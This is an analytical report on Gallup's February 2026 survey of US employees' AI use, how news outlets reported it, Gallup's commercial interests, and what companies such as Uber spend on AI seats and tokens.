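# Corporate AI Spending and Employee AI Use in Gallup's February 2026 Survey

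## The April 2026 reports and the survey behind them

Gallup, the American polling and consulting company, runs a quarterly survey that asks US employees how often they use artificial intelligence in their jobs. It surveyed 23,717 of them in February 2026, and several news organizations reported the results on April 13. The most pointed account was an exclusive on the news site Semafor, *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, by its technology reporter, Rachyl Jones (2026). Jones wrote that companies had spent billions of dollars on AI for their workforces, but adoption still lagged "across major economies" for reasons that had been unclear. According to Jones, Gallup's new data helped explain why. Nearly half of the workers who were not using AI had ethical objections to it or worried about data privacy and security, and others feared being replaced or felt unprepared. Jones concluded that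 executives' efforts to address these concerns had fallen short. Jones also wrote that 65% of employees who used AI reported positive outcomes and 21% called it transformational, figures that are hard to reconcile with what Gallup itself published.

The argument is that employers pay for AI, the tools reach employees, many employees don't use them, and work changes less than the buyers had hoped. A survey of employees is good evidence for some of these claims and almost none for others. Jones's text also gives no sample size, field dates or country, so a reader could easily mistake American findings for international ones.

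The Associated Press published its own story the same day. In *Why some workers are embracing AI while others won't use it*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) emphasized that more employees were using AI frequently and more were also afraid that technology would take their jobs. Fortune reprinted the story on April 14 under a harsher headline, *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026). One interviewee, a social worker in northern Virginia, regularly uses AI to find health care resources for patients and also thinks it could soon replace him. His case is a good reason not to sort workers into cheerful users and fearful abstainers.

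The third report of that day, Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace*, focuses on how AI use varies by rank and barely mentions money or ethics. Where employers make AI tools available, 67% of leaders use them at least a few times a week, compared with 46% of individual contributors, Gallup's term for employees below the managerial ranks.

Most of this coverage rests on two Gallup articles by Andy Kemp. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* describes the workforce as a whole, reporting how many people use AI, how many say their employer has adopted it, and what they report about hiring, layoffs, productivity and job fears. *AI in the Workplace* covers only organizations that already offer AI tools and examines what distinguishes the people who use them from those who don't. Axios quotes the second article on why leaders use AI more, and the AP story draws on findings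 that appear in both.

### How Gallup ran the survey

Gallup conducted the survey from February 4 to 19, 2026. Respondents filled in a web questionnaire without an interviewer. They were all adults working full time or part time for organizations in the United States, a definition that appears to exclude people who work only for themselves. All belonged to the Gallup Panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. Gallup recruits the panel by random sampling, unlike the many online polls that accept anyone who volunteers.

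Even with random recruitment, survey answers may not be representative, because some kinds of people respond more readily than others. Gallup corrects for this by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more and those of overrepresented groups less. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, the web page where the company keeps its running figures on AI at work, lists the traits it adjusts for as gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, with targets from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The omission of occupation and industry may be a weakness, because AI use differs a great deal between kinds of work, and a web panel could plausibly include too many people who spend their days at a computer. Weighting by education will correct for part of any such imbalance, though probably not all of it.

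Gallup puts the margin of sampling error at plus or minus 0.9 percentage points for the full sample. Some arithmetic shows what that number contains. For a simple random sample of 23,717 people and a result near 50%, the textbook margin at the customary 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 23,717) ≈ 0.0064, or about 0.6 points.

The published margin is larger than that of a simple random sample of the same size, most likely because weighting makes estimates less stable. The squared ratio of the two margins is about 2, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample half its size, some 12,000 people. That is still very precise for a national poll. The rise in the share of employees who use AI, from 46% in the previous quarter to 50% in February, is too large to be explained by chance in who answered.

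The 0.9-point margin of error quoted in the AP and Axios stories does not apply to subgroups, which are the source of many of the findings that made headlines. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a group one quarter as large has twice the margin. For 1,000 respondents within this survey, it would be about 4.4 points if weighting affected them as it affects everyone else. A gap of two or three points between two small groups may therefore be due to chance.

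The survey is also subject to errors other than sampling error. Gallup cautions that question wording and practical difficulties can bias a poll, and all the data are self-reported. Nobody checked software logs to see whether an employee who ticked "a few times a week" had opened the tool that often.

### Users, non-users and holdouts

The survey asks employees how often they use AI at work, with six possible answers that run from daily to never. Gallup then groups these answers, and readers can misinterpret the group names if they don't know which answers each group includes.

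| Group | Use of AI at work | Share of all employees, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | Daily or a few times a week | 28%, including 13% who use it daily |
| Infrequent user | A few times a month or a few times a year | About 22% |
| Non-user | Once a year or less, or never | About 50% |

In its reports, Gallup counts anyone in the first two rows as an AI user. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter once every three months counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. This is how half of US employees could be AI users at work in February 2026 even though nearly three quarters used it less than a few times a week or not at all.

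A holdout is a non-user whose organization makes AI tools available. Semafor's story depends on distinguishing holdouts from other non-users, because only holdouts leave an employer's investment unused. Other non-users may be just as uninterested in AI, but their employers haven't offered them any.

The survey also relies on employees to report whether their employer has adopted AI. Gallup asks whether, to the best of their knowledge, their organization has implemented AI technology or tools to improve its practices, and it counts those who say yes as employees of AI-adopting organizations. In February they were 41% of the workforce. This is a share of employees rather than companies, and because it depends on what employees know, two people at the same firm could answer differently. Since the third quarter of 2025, respondents have been able to answer "don't know," and Gallup warns that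 results from then on are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

Kemp's article on holdouts uses a slightly different phrase, organizations that "make AI tools available," and its text does not say how Gallup established that. The two groups must overlap heavily, but they may not be identical, because a company can let staff use a chatbot without integrating it into anything, and it can run AI in a warehouse system that most of its staff never use.

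The group a percentage is drawn from therefore matters as much as the percentage itself. Across the whole workforce, including the many employees whose employers offer no AI, 28% are frequent users. In the figures that Axios reported, even individual contributors, the group with the lowest rate, are at 46%, but that share counts only those who have AI tools available. A writer can thus make adoption look slow or fast by choosing between the two numbers, without misquoting Gallup.

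Some reports also misstate which group a percentage describes. The Axios report opens by saying that half of Americans use AI at work, but Gallup's figure is half of *employed* Americans. Semafor's "nearly half" is a share of "the workers who aren't using AI," while the corresponding figures in Kemp's article on holdouts cover only non-users in organizations where AI is available. O'Brien and Sanders kept that condition. Without it, the figure seems to describe all non-users, about half the American workforce, rather than a smaller group with a particular reason to have formed an opinion.

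The survey cannot support two of Semafor's claims. It covers only the United States, so it cannot show that adoption lags across major economies. The closest Kemp's articles come to foreign evidence is a reference to studies of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, but those studies concern chief executives' reports of productivity, not how many employees use AI. The survey also has no questions about spending, and few employees would know what their company pays for AI. The billions in spending in Jones's opening sentence therefore need another source.

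### Gallup's stake in the story

The Semafor article also reported that Gallup and Microsoft, a large seller of workplace AI, were about to launch a set of questions on AI within the Gallup World Poll, covering more than 140 countries. Jones wrote that they would announce the questions that Monday at Semafor World Economy, Semafor's own conference. The World Poll is separate from the employee survey. Gallup's *Comprehensive Global Research That Drives Strategic Leadership* dates it to 2005 and says it represents over 95% of the world's adults.

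That conference opened in Washington on April 13, the day the exclusive ran, with more than 500 chief executives and officials due to speak (Banjo, 2026, *More than 500 global CEOs, policymakers and cabinet secretaries gather*). Gallup was one of its backers. A month earlier, *Semafor World Economy Announces 30+ Global Partners* (Oppenheim, 2026) had described the partners as companies choosing to invest in the forum and quoted Gallup's chairman, Jim Clifton, calling Gallup a founding partner. Microsoft is not on the list, though its subsidiary LinkedIn is. Gallup's chief executive, Jon Clifton, was listed in Semafor's program to appear on stage with Semafor's general manager and head of public affairs. In Semafor's *Ben’s view*, published on April 13, editor-in-chief Ben Smith wrote of "our partners at Gallup" and promised readers more of Gallup's findings in the conference newsletter and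 in an installation at the venue.

Gallup and Semafor's relationship seems to be older than the 2026 conference. *Semafor (website)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weaker source than the others, mentions a data partnership and Semafor offices inside Gallup's Washington headquarters. Jones's article names the conference where the announcement was made, but its text does not mention that Gallup is a conference partner.

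Gallup also sells data and consulting to organizations that want their staff to use AI more. Gallup's *AI Adoption* advertises this package as an "AI Readiness and Adoption solution" and tells executives that "AI can only transform your business if your people use it." Jones's article makes the same point in nearly the same words, but presents it as something the data highlight. Kemp's article on holdouts ends by inviting readers to "Help your employees move from AI hesitation to consistent use."

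Gallup's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its interpretation of the survey, but not to doubt the counts. Gallup has published its method, and misreporting the numbers could do serious harm to a firm that depends on its polling. But a company that coaches managers has a commercial reason to present low AI use as a problem and to find that better management is the remedy. It has less reason to dwell on the possibility that some holdouts are right that AI is of little use in their work. To its credit, Kemp's article does raise that possibility, noting that current AI is less relevant to some occupations than to others.

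### What became of the global survey

The module has since produced partial results. Its preparation had already revealed problems that any survey of AI use has to face. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. Participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools or predictive business systems. An abstract definition confused them, so the final questionnaire names specific tools and common uses. If American employees think the same way, some who tell Gallup they never use AI may be using it every day inside other software.

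The "daily" category also proved too coarse. It combined people who used AI once a day with people who used it many times a day, and the two groups had quite different habits and attitudes. Gallup split the category for the World Poll, but daily use is still the highest category in the published figures from the US employee survey.

Gallup released the first findings, covering 37 countries, on September 22, 2026, in Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026). Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reported that about 1,000 people in each country had answered between April and July, and that India, Australia and Malaysia were not yet included. Positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, according to Chalfant's Semafor article, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*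 (2026). The United States was one of the three exceptions, and Begeek reported that 68% of daily users there say they are worried.

Press accounts disagree on how many people use AI. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026), in the tech publication 404 Media, reported that a median of 43% used AI tools daily. *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE published by ABC Color, said that an average of 57% had never used AI. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 43% is almost certainly the share who have ever used AI rather than the share who use it daily.

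Even when read correctly, these figures do not yet support Semafor's claim about major economies. They describe all adults, employed or not. Gallup told Gault that an employed person counts as a daily user if they use AI every day for work or personal reasons, so someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening but never uses AI at work would qualify. Results for several of the largest economies were also still missing. Diego-Rosell said in September that he had not yet seen those for Germany or France.

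## What companies spend on AI and how much of it reaches employees

The "billions" in Jones's opening sentence could refer to any of four kinds of spending. Technology firms build data centers, which house the chips that AI runs on. Other companies buy software licenses for their staff, usually at a fixed monthly price per person, known as a seat. Many also pay by the token, the small unit of text that AI suppliers use to measure and bill usage. They also pay for services, such as consultants who connect AI to company systems and courses that teach employees how to use it. The last three make up enterprise AI spending, which is what companies pay to use AI. Even that spending doesn't always give employees an AI tool. For example, a bank may pay for a fraud-detection model that its tellers never see.

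### Gartner's trillions

The largest totals come from Gartner, a research and advisory company whose clients include buyers and sellers of technology. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that the world would spend $2.52 trillion on AI in 2026, 44% more than in 2025. In May, it raised the forecast to $2.59 trillion.

| Market | January forecast for 2026, $ billion | May forecast for 2026, $ billion | Share of May total |
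|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1,366 | 1,432 | 55% |
| AI services | 589 | 586 | 23% |
| AI software | 452 | 453 | 17% |
| AI models | 26 | 33 | 1% |
| Cybersecurity, development platforms and data | 94 | 93 | 4% |
| Total | 2,528 | 2,596 | 100% |

Infrastructure makes up more than half of the May total and about 96% of the increase since January. It consists of servers, processors, network equipment, rented computing capacity and devices, and Gartner expects technology vendors to drive most of that spending. The cost of getting employees to use AI is therefore probably at most half of the $2.59 trillion total.

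The remaining $1.16 trillion is a rough guide to enterprise AI spending, because technology firms and governments also buy software and services, and ordinary companies rent some of the infrastructure. Gartner's categories also don't exactly match the four flows. For example, the $33 billion for models can't be all that the world spends on tokens, because companies also pay for models through the price of other software.

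Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said in May, "Enterprises have yet to really flex their spending potential." He was comparing ordinary companies with the technology firms and hyperscalers (operators of the largest cloud data centers) that have driven spending so far. According to Lovelock, most organizations prefer small projects that make existing work a little more efficient, and their technology chiefs then struggle to prove that the money was well spent. He expects 2026 to be the turning point.

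In January, Lovelock had also said that companies would mostly get AI in 2026 from software suppliers they already used. Workers at these companies may find a new AI feature in a familiar program without having asked for it or received any training.

### What a typical firm spends

A better estimate for the United States comes from *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), based on a March 2026 survey of executives about their own firms' spending on AI software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and support from IT staff. The average, weighted toward larger employers, was $1,358 per employee in 2025 and an expected $2,068 in 2026. Multiplying the 2026 figure by the number of private-sector employees outside farming gives about $280 billion.

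Jones's "billions" is therefore accurate, but few firms spend close to the average. More than half of the respondents expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned at least $2,800. The economists had already reduced the effect of the most extreme answers. Without that adjustment, the 2026 average would have been $3,108. Spending also varies by industry, from nearly $900 per employee in manufacturing to $3,470 in professional and business services.

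For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, mostly chief financial officers, and called AI adoption "widespread but shallow." The median firm with at least 500 employees expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm $357. A follow-up survey, described in the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2026), asked 183 of the chief financial officers how they would divide the money. Large firms planned to put 54% into subscriptions, services and training, 31% into developing their own systems and 13% into hardware. At smaller firms the shares were 65%, 24% and 7%.

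Hardware is a minor expense for firms that use AI, although infrastructure dominates Gartner's totals. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues explain in *AI, productivity, and work* that technology firms build much of the infrastructure and other companies rent it.

Neither survey reports training separately, but the totals leave little money for it. A large firm with median spending and the average split would have about $140 per employee a year for subscriptions, services and training combined. Ngo and Waddell (2026) write in *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* that many firms have been paying for subscriptions or training to work out how best to use AI.

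Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, analyzes transactions from more than 70,000 businesses. According to TechInformed, Ramp's summer report put monthly AI spending at $12 per employee for the median business paying for AI and $7,401 for the top 1%. In June, The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (2026) reported Ramp's figure for the top 10% as $611. The $12 median may overstate spending by American businesses as a whole, because Ramp's customers are generally keener on technology than other firms, as the research firm SemiAnalysis points out.

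### How many businesses use AI

Most US businesses had not adopted AI when Gallup ran its February survey. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% used it from December 2025 to early May 2026. Just over 21% used it in the second quarter, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Fortune's December article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cited Census figures showing that a quarter of businesses used AI.

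These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, when the Census Bureau broadened its question from whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Counting businesses also makes adoption look rarer than counting workers does, because small firms count as much as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% did when weighted by employment. The 32% is more comparable to Gallup's 41% of employees who say their organization has adopted AI. The two figures still differ, perhaps because Gallup surveys employees, while the Census Bureau data behind the 32% come from businesses. Surveys of executives can produce much higher figures, such as the 78% of US firms that Barrero and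 colleagues cite from their earlier study.

### What it costs when employees don't use AI

Whether a holdout wastes the employer's money depends on how the employer pays. Suppose a company buys N seats at a monthly price p. It pays N × p whether or not anyone logs in. If a share f of the licensed staff are frequent users, the cost per frequent user is

(N × p) ÷ (f × N) = p ÷ f.

If every individual contributor with AI available had a seat and 46% used AI frequently, as Gallup found, the cost per frequent user would be about 2.2 times the seat price (1 ÷ 0.46). At a hypothetical seat price of $30 a month, that is about $65 a month. A company with 1,000 such employees would pay $30,000 a month, including $16,200 for the 540 who are not frequent users.

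The formula assigns no value to infrequent users' seats, but a lawyer who uses AI twice a month to check a long contract might justify the cost of the whole subscription. The result also depends on who gets a seat. An employer that licenses only the people who ask for one can raise f and cut its bill without gaining any users.

Under token billing, a holdout costs almost nothing. Uber, the ride-hailing company, has published a formula that shows why. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks spending down as

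total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token.

The formula describes work with agents, AI programs that carry out a task in many steps. A session is one stretch of such work, a turn is one exchange within it, and a single turn can send many requests to the model. Employees who never start a session add nothing to the employer's running costs, and the heaviest users add the most. The employer may still have wasted what it spent on training and setup for employees who don't use AI.

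It is unusual for the cost of office technology to rise with each use. David Kryscynski, a professor of strategy at Rutgers University, observed in Canadian HR Reporter's *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar* that once a company had given an employee a personal computer, each additional use cost almost nothing. With tokens, every use costs something, and an employee can set up agents that start more agents.

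Suppliers have been moving business customers toward billing based on use. Anthropic replaced a flat fee with usage charges, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). The difference in cost can be large. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of two suppliers but paid each only $100, on individual plans that large companies can no longer buy.

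Companies are spending more on AI even though tokens have become cheaper, because they use so many more of them. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a brief from the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved over a year while consumption grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the quantity, a company's bill would be 2.75 times as large.

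### Uber's budget

Uber's employees took to AI faster than its budget allowed. The company encouraged its engineers, about 5,000 people, to use AI coding tools as much as possible, and ranked usage on internal leaderboards. In April 2026, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already." *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (2026), the article that quoted him, named Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as the main cause.

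Later reports differ on which budget Uber used up. Angelo says it spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, says it spent its IT budget in the first quarter, which would be a far bigger overrun and is probably a mistake. Willison adds that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. The overrun may therefore reflect a poor forecast as much as wasteful use.

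Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast in May that it was very hard to connect the growth in AI use with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, though he acknowledged that Uber might be shipping more. According to the engineering institution IET, he also said that Uber would have to start weighing the cost of tokens against headcount.

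By early June, Uber had capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month per AI coding tool, a spokesperson told Bloomberg for *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) omits "per tool", which makes the limit look stricter than it was. An engineer with two tools could spend $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year, which Willison put at about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's US software engineers. If all 5,000 engineers had done that, Uber would have spent $180 million a year.

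In August, Uber's finance chief said overall AI spending was "broadly stable," according to Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases*. Medisetty, an Uber engineer, wrote that between February and August, weekly users of the company's agents grew sevenfold and weekly requests grew 9.4-fold, while total spending had roughly leveled off since April. For a fixed model, the cost per 1,000 requests was almost 34% below its peak, and the cost per session was 52% below its June peak.

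Much of the saving came from settings that employees would hardly notice. Uber, for example, sends simpler tasks to cheaper models and automatically shortens conversations once they reach 400,000 tokens. It also changed how long it stores conversations. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, and rereading a stored copy costs a tenth of the normal price. Storing the copy costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes or twice the normal price for an hour. If an engineer stops for ten minutes, five-minute storage costs 2.5 times the normal price because Uber has to store the conversation twice, while one-hour storage costs 2.1 times, including the reread.

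Uber had also changed how it limits spending. Medisetty describes an allowance shared across tools, which seems to have replaced the limit of $1,500 per tool. Medisetty says engineers get alerts as they approach the allowance and need a manager's approval to spend more, and that the aim was to avoid strict caps.

Uber's figures are less conclusive than they look. Use grew from February, but spending was stable only from April, after costs had already risen, so dividing one by the other would exaggerate the gain in efficiency. Measuring savings from a peak also makes them look larger. Requests are a poor measure of employee use because automated agents start a growing share of the sessions.

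Uber overspent its AI budget at a time when many of the employees who would later use agents every week were not yet doing so. Medisetty's count of weekly agent users, which includes employees outside engineering, was only a seventh as large in February as in August. AAIF's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk by Uber staff, reports that over 90% of Uber's engineers used AI tools every month, but that figure excludes other employees and isn't limited to agents.

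### Limits at other companies

Other large companies curbed their AI spending during 2026. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that AT&T, Meta and Walmart were limiting AI use. Amazon and Meta had shut down their usage leaderboards in May, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta's leaderboard had tracked 85,000 employees, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Canadian HR Reporter.

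The limits Tilo describes at other companies vary widely. Microsoft reportedly cut its internal spending on Anthropic's Claude by more than a third, from a projected bill of over $1 billion a year. Apple reportedly lowered the allowance for some engineers to $200 a day and planned to cut it to $25 for some teams. Accenture, a consultancy, capped central funding for one Claude product at $29 per employee per month, so six months of that funding is less than the reported daily allowance for some Apple engineers.

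### Whether the same companies have high spending and low use

A company can spend heavily on AI even if few of its employees use it. It can buy seats for everyone when few people log in, or a few heavy users can run up a large bill for tokens. In a company of 1,000 people, 50 engineers who each spent $3,000 a month would bring the average to $150 per employee, more than 12 times Ramp's median, even if the other 950 never used AI. An executive at the chipmaker Nvidia said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that his team's computing already cost far more than its staff.

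But much of the contrast between high spending and low use probably comes from differences between companies. SemiAnalysis estimates that the top tenth of customers by spending provide most of AI suppliers' revenue, while most businesses pay little or nothing. The budget overruns in the news happened mainly at technology firms, whose engineers were using AI heavily. Many of the non-users in Gallup's survey, by contrast, have no AI license to leave unused.

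Semafor's account best fits employers that have paid for AI licenses their staff don't use. We don't know how common this is, because Gallup doesn't ask what employers spend and Ramp's payment records don't show how many employees use what their company buys.

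## How far employee use trails company rollouts

In Gallup's February 2026 survey, more employees used AI (50%) than said their employer had adopted it (41%). Employee use trails company adoption only when the count is limited to frequent users (28%) or daily users (13%).

### Using AI without a rollout

At least 9% of US employees were using AI at work in February without reporting that their organization had adopted it, since 50% used AI and 41% reported adoption. The true figure is higher because many employees in organizations that have adopted AI don't use it.

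Some of these employees probably bring their own tools, since many chatbots are free and run in a web browser, without help from the IT department. Others may use AI their employer supplied without having heard of an official rollout. Kemp suggested both explanations in *AI Use at Work Rises* for a similar gap in the third quarter of 2025, when 45% of employees used AI and 37% said their organization had implemented it. Another 40% said it had not, and 23% did not know.

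Employees far from the decisions were the least likely to know whether their organization had adopted AI. Among individual contributors, 26% didn't know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. About one in five employees still didn't know in early 2026. If everyone who answered yes or no was right, between 41% and about 61% of employees in February worked for organizations that had adopted AI.

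An older comparison makes employees look even less informed, though much of the 60-point gap it found may have nothing to do with awareness. In Gallup's *AI in the Workplace: Answering 3 Big Questions*, Den Houter (2024) reported that 93% of human resources chiefs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, said their company had begun using AI. Only 33% of all employees said their company had, and Den Houter concluded that most workers were unaware of these efforts. But most Americans don't work for a Fortune 500 company, and a company can start using AI in one department without affecting the others.

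Using a personal AI tool isn't necessarily unsanctioned use, meaning use of AI the employer hasn't approved. According to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, only 30% of employees in mid-2025 said their organization had guidelines or formal policies on AI. Many of the rest may have had no AI rules at work, or may not have known about them.

The best-known figure on unsanctioned use comes from a 2025 study by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study found employees using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks at more than 90% of companies, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*. The 90% is a share of companies, so a company where a few employees use their own accounts counts the same as one where all of them do. The sample was also small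 and selective. Makridis (2026) notes in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* that the researchers reviewed publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, sells software that helps employees use other software. It surveyed 2,050 office and hybrid workers and 1,700 senior leaders at large employers in 14 countries. Its *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026) reports that at least 45% of workers had used unsanctioned AI tools in the past 30 days. But 34% said they didn't know which tools their employer approved, so some of the answers about unsanctioned use must be guesses. The sample also excludes small firms and most manual work. Unsanctioned use is evidently common in large offices, but nobody has a good estimate for the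 whole American workforce.

### Gallup's figures from 2023 to August 2026

Gallup asked about AI use once a year until 2025 and has asked every quarter since then.

| Survey | AI users | Frequent users | Daily users | Say their organization has integrated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second quarter | 21% | 11% | 4% | – |
| 2024, second quarter | 28% | 12% | 4% | 33% (old question) |
| 2025, second quarter | 40% | 19% | 8% | 44% (old question) |
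| 2025, third quarter | 45% | 23% | 10% | 37% (new question) |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 46% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| 2026, February | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| 2026, May | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| 2026, August | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

Makridis calculated the 2024 figures for all users and frequent users from Gallup's data. They cover employees aged 20 to 65 and may be a point or two lower than Gallup's own figures would be, as Makridis's 2023 figures are. The daily figure for 2023 comes from *AI at Work, Quantified*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The August 2026 figures were still the latest when Gallup published *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) in November.

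Since 2023, the share of employees who use AI has grown about two and a half times, the share who use it frequently has nearly tripled, and the share who use it daily has quadrupled. Most of those counted as non-users never use AI, rather than trying it once a year. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* reports that 49% of employees answered "never", at a time when non-users made up 54%.

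The last column has a break where Gallup added the "don't know" option. Within three months, the share saying yes fell from 44% to 37%, and the share saying no fell from 56% to 40%. The drop in yes answers is very unlikely to mean that employers were abandoning AI that quickly. If nothing else changed, about 7 of the 23 points of "don't know" came from people who would have said yes and 16 from people who would have said no. Employees who had to guess before the option was added therefore seem to have guessed no about twice as often as yes.

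The largest shift since Gallup changed the question was a six-point rise in reported organizational AI adoption between February and May 2026. Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, argues that this was real growth because the share of employees who didn't know whether their organization had adopted AI stayed at about one in five. If employees had only become better informed about old rollouts, that share should have fallen. The argument is reasonable, but the share could also have stayed the same because as many people joined the "don't know" group as left it.

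Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), which covers the May figures, says that a third "haven't incorporated it into daily work." That third is almost certainly the employees who said their organization had not adopted AI, since 47% said it had and about 20% didn't know. The figure doesn't measure how many people use AI in their daily work, which was far less than two thirds.

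### Who became a frequent user

Because Gallup surveys many of the same people repeatedly, Makridis, an economist who works with the company, could track how individuals' AI use changed. The paper finds that frequent use has risen since 2024 mostly because infrequent users began using AI more often, not because new people took it up. By 2024, about one in five infrequent users had become frequent users since the previous survey. That rate reached one in three by the second quarter of 2025 and was about one in four by early 2026.

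Infrequent users have made up about a fifth of employees since mid-2025, while frequent users have kept increasing, which fits this account. Overall, the share of employees who use AI rose from about 28% in 2024 to 50% in February 2026, so more than a fifth of the workforce, on balance, started using it. The infrequent group kept its size only because new users replaced those who began using AI more often.

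The paper's own averages also suggest that many people skipped the middle step. Between one survey and the next, 27.9% of infrequent users became frequent users, compared with 8.4% of non-users. But in mid-2025 there were about three times as many non-users. Out of every 100 employees, the average rates would give

20 infrequent users × 0.279 ≈ 5.6 new frequent users

60 non-users × 0.084 ≈ 5.0 new frequent users.

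This calculation is rough because the averages mix surveys taken a year apart with surveys taken three months apart. It suggests that an infrequent user is much more likely than a non-user to become a frequent user, but that the two groups may have contributed similar numbers of new frequent users.

On average, 17.5% of infrequent users and 7.1% of frequent users had become non-users by the next survey. Some of that change is probably noise, since people don't remember exactly how often they use AI, but Gallup's non-users must include people who have tried AI at work and stopped.

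### Gallup's "integration-adoption lag"

Gallup subtracts the 32% who were frequent users from the 49% figure for August 2026 and calls the result the "integration-adoption lag." It concludes that implementing AI doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The conclusion is right, but the subtraction is poor evidence for it. Gallup's web page also describes the 49% as a share of US organizations, but it is a share of employees.

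It's tempting to read the 17-point difference as the share of employees who have AI at work and don't use it. It isn't, partly because the 32% includes frequent users whose employers, as far as they know, have not adopted AI. Let A be the share of employees in AI-adopting organizations, r the rate of frequent use among them, and s the rate among everyone else. The share of all employees who are frequent users is then

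F = A × r + (1 − A) × s,

and the share who work in AI-adopting organizations but are not frequent users is A × (1 − r). Subtracting F from A gives

A − F = A × (1 − r) − (1 − A) × s.

The lag is therefore too small by (1 − A) × s, the share of employees who use AI frequently and work outside AI-adopting organizations.

Gallup did not publish the share of employees in AI-adopting organizations who were frequent users, so this example, using February's figures, assumes it was half.

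- Frequent users in AI-adopting organizations: 41 × 0.5 = 20.5 points
- Frequent users everywhere else: 28 − 20.5 = 7.5 points
- Employees in AI-adopting organizations who are not frequent users: 41 − 20.5 = 20.5 points

So employees at AI-adopting organizations would account for about 20 of the 28 points, and everyone else for about 8. Subtracting 28 from 41 gives a lag of 13 points, but the share of employees who had a rollout and were not frequent users would be about 50% larger, at about 20 points.

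The assumption is reasonable. Kemp reported that in organizations that make AI tools available, rates of frequent use ranged from 46% for individual contributors, by far the largest group, to 67% for leaders. If the overall rate inside AI-adopting organizations were 46%, about 9 of the 28 points would come from outside them. If it were 60%, about 3 would. The 13-point lag would be correct only if there were no frequent users outside these organizations, which would require a rate of 68% inside.

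Besides holdouts, the 20-point gap includes infrequent users, who may already use AI as much as their jobs allow, and people whose employer has adopted AI but hasn't given it to them. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis surveyed businesses in its district, which covers parts of the Midwest and South. Its *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports that 34% of firms said a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and another 25% were still testing it.

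Half of all American employees were non-users in February. In the example, at most 20.5 points of that half could have been in organizations that had adopted AI. The remaining 29.5 points or more, about three fifths of all non-users, would then work for organizations that had not adopted AI as far as they knew, so most non-users may have had no company rollout to take part in.

The lag is also a bad measure of progress. It was 14 points in the third quarter of 2025, 12 in the fourth, 13 in February 2026 and 17 in May. It grew in the spring because reported adoption by employers rose by six points, while frequent use by employees rose by two. An employer that introduces AI in April will widen the lag in May even if its staff use the tools frequently by autumn.

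### Other surveys of American workers

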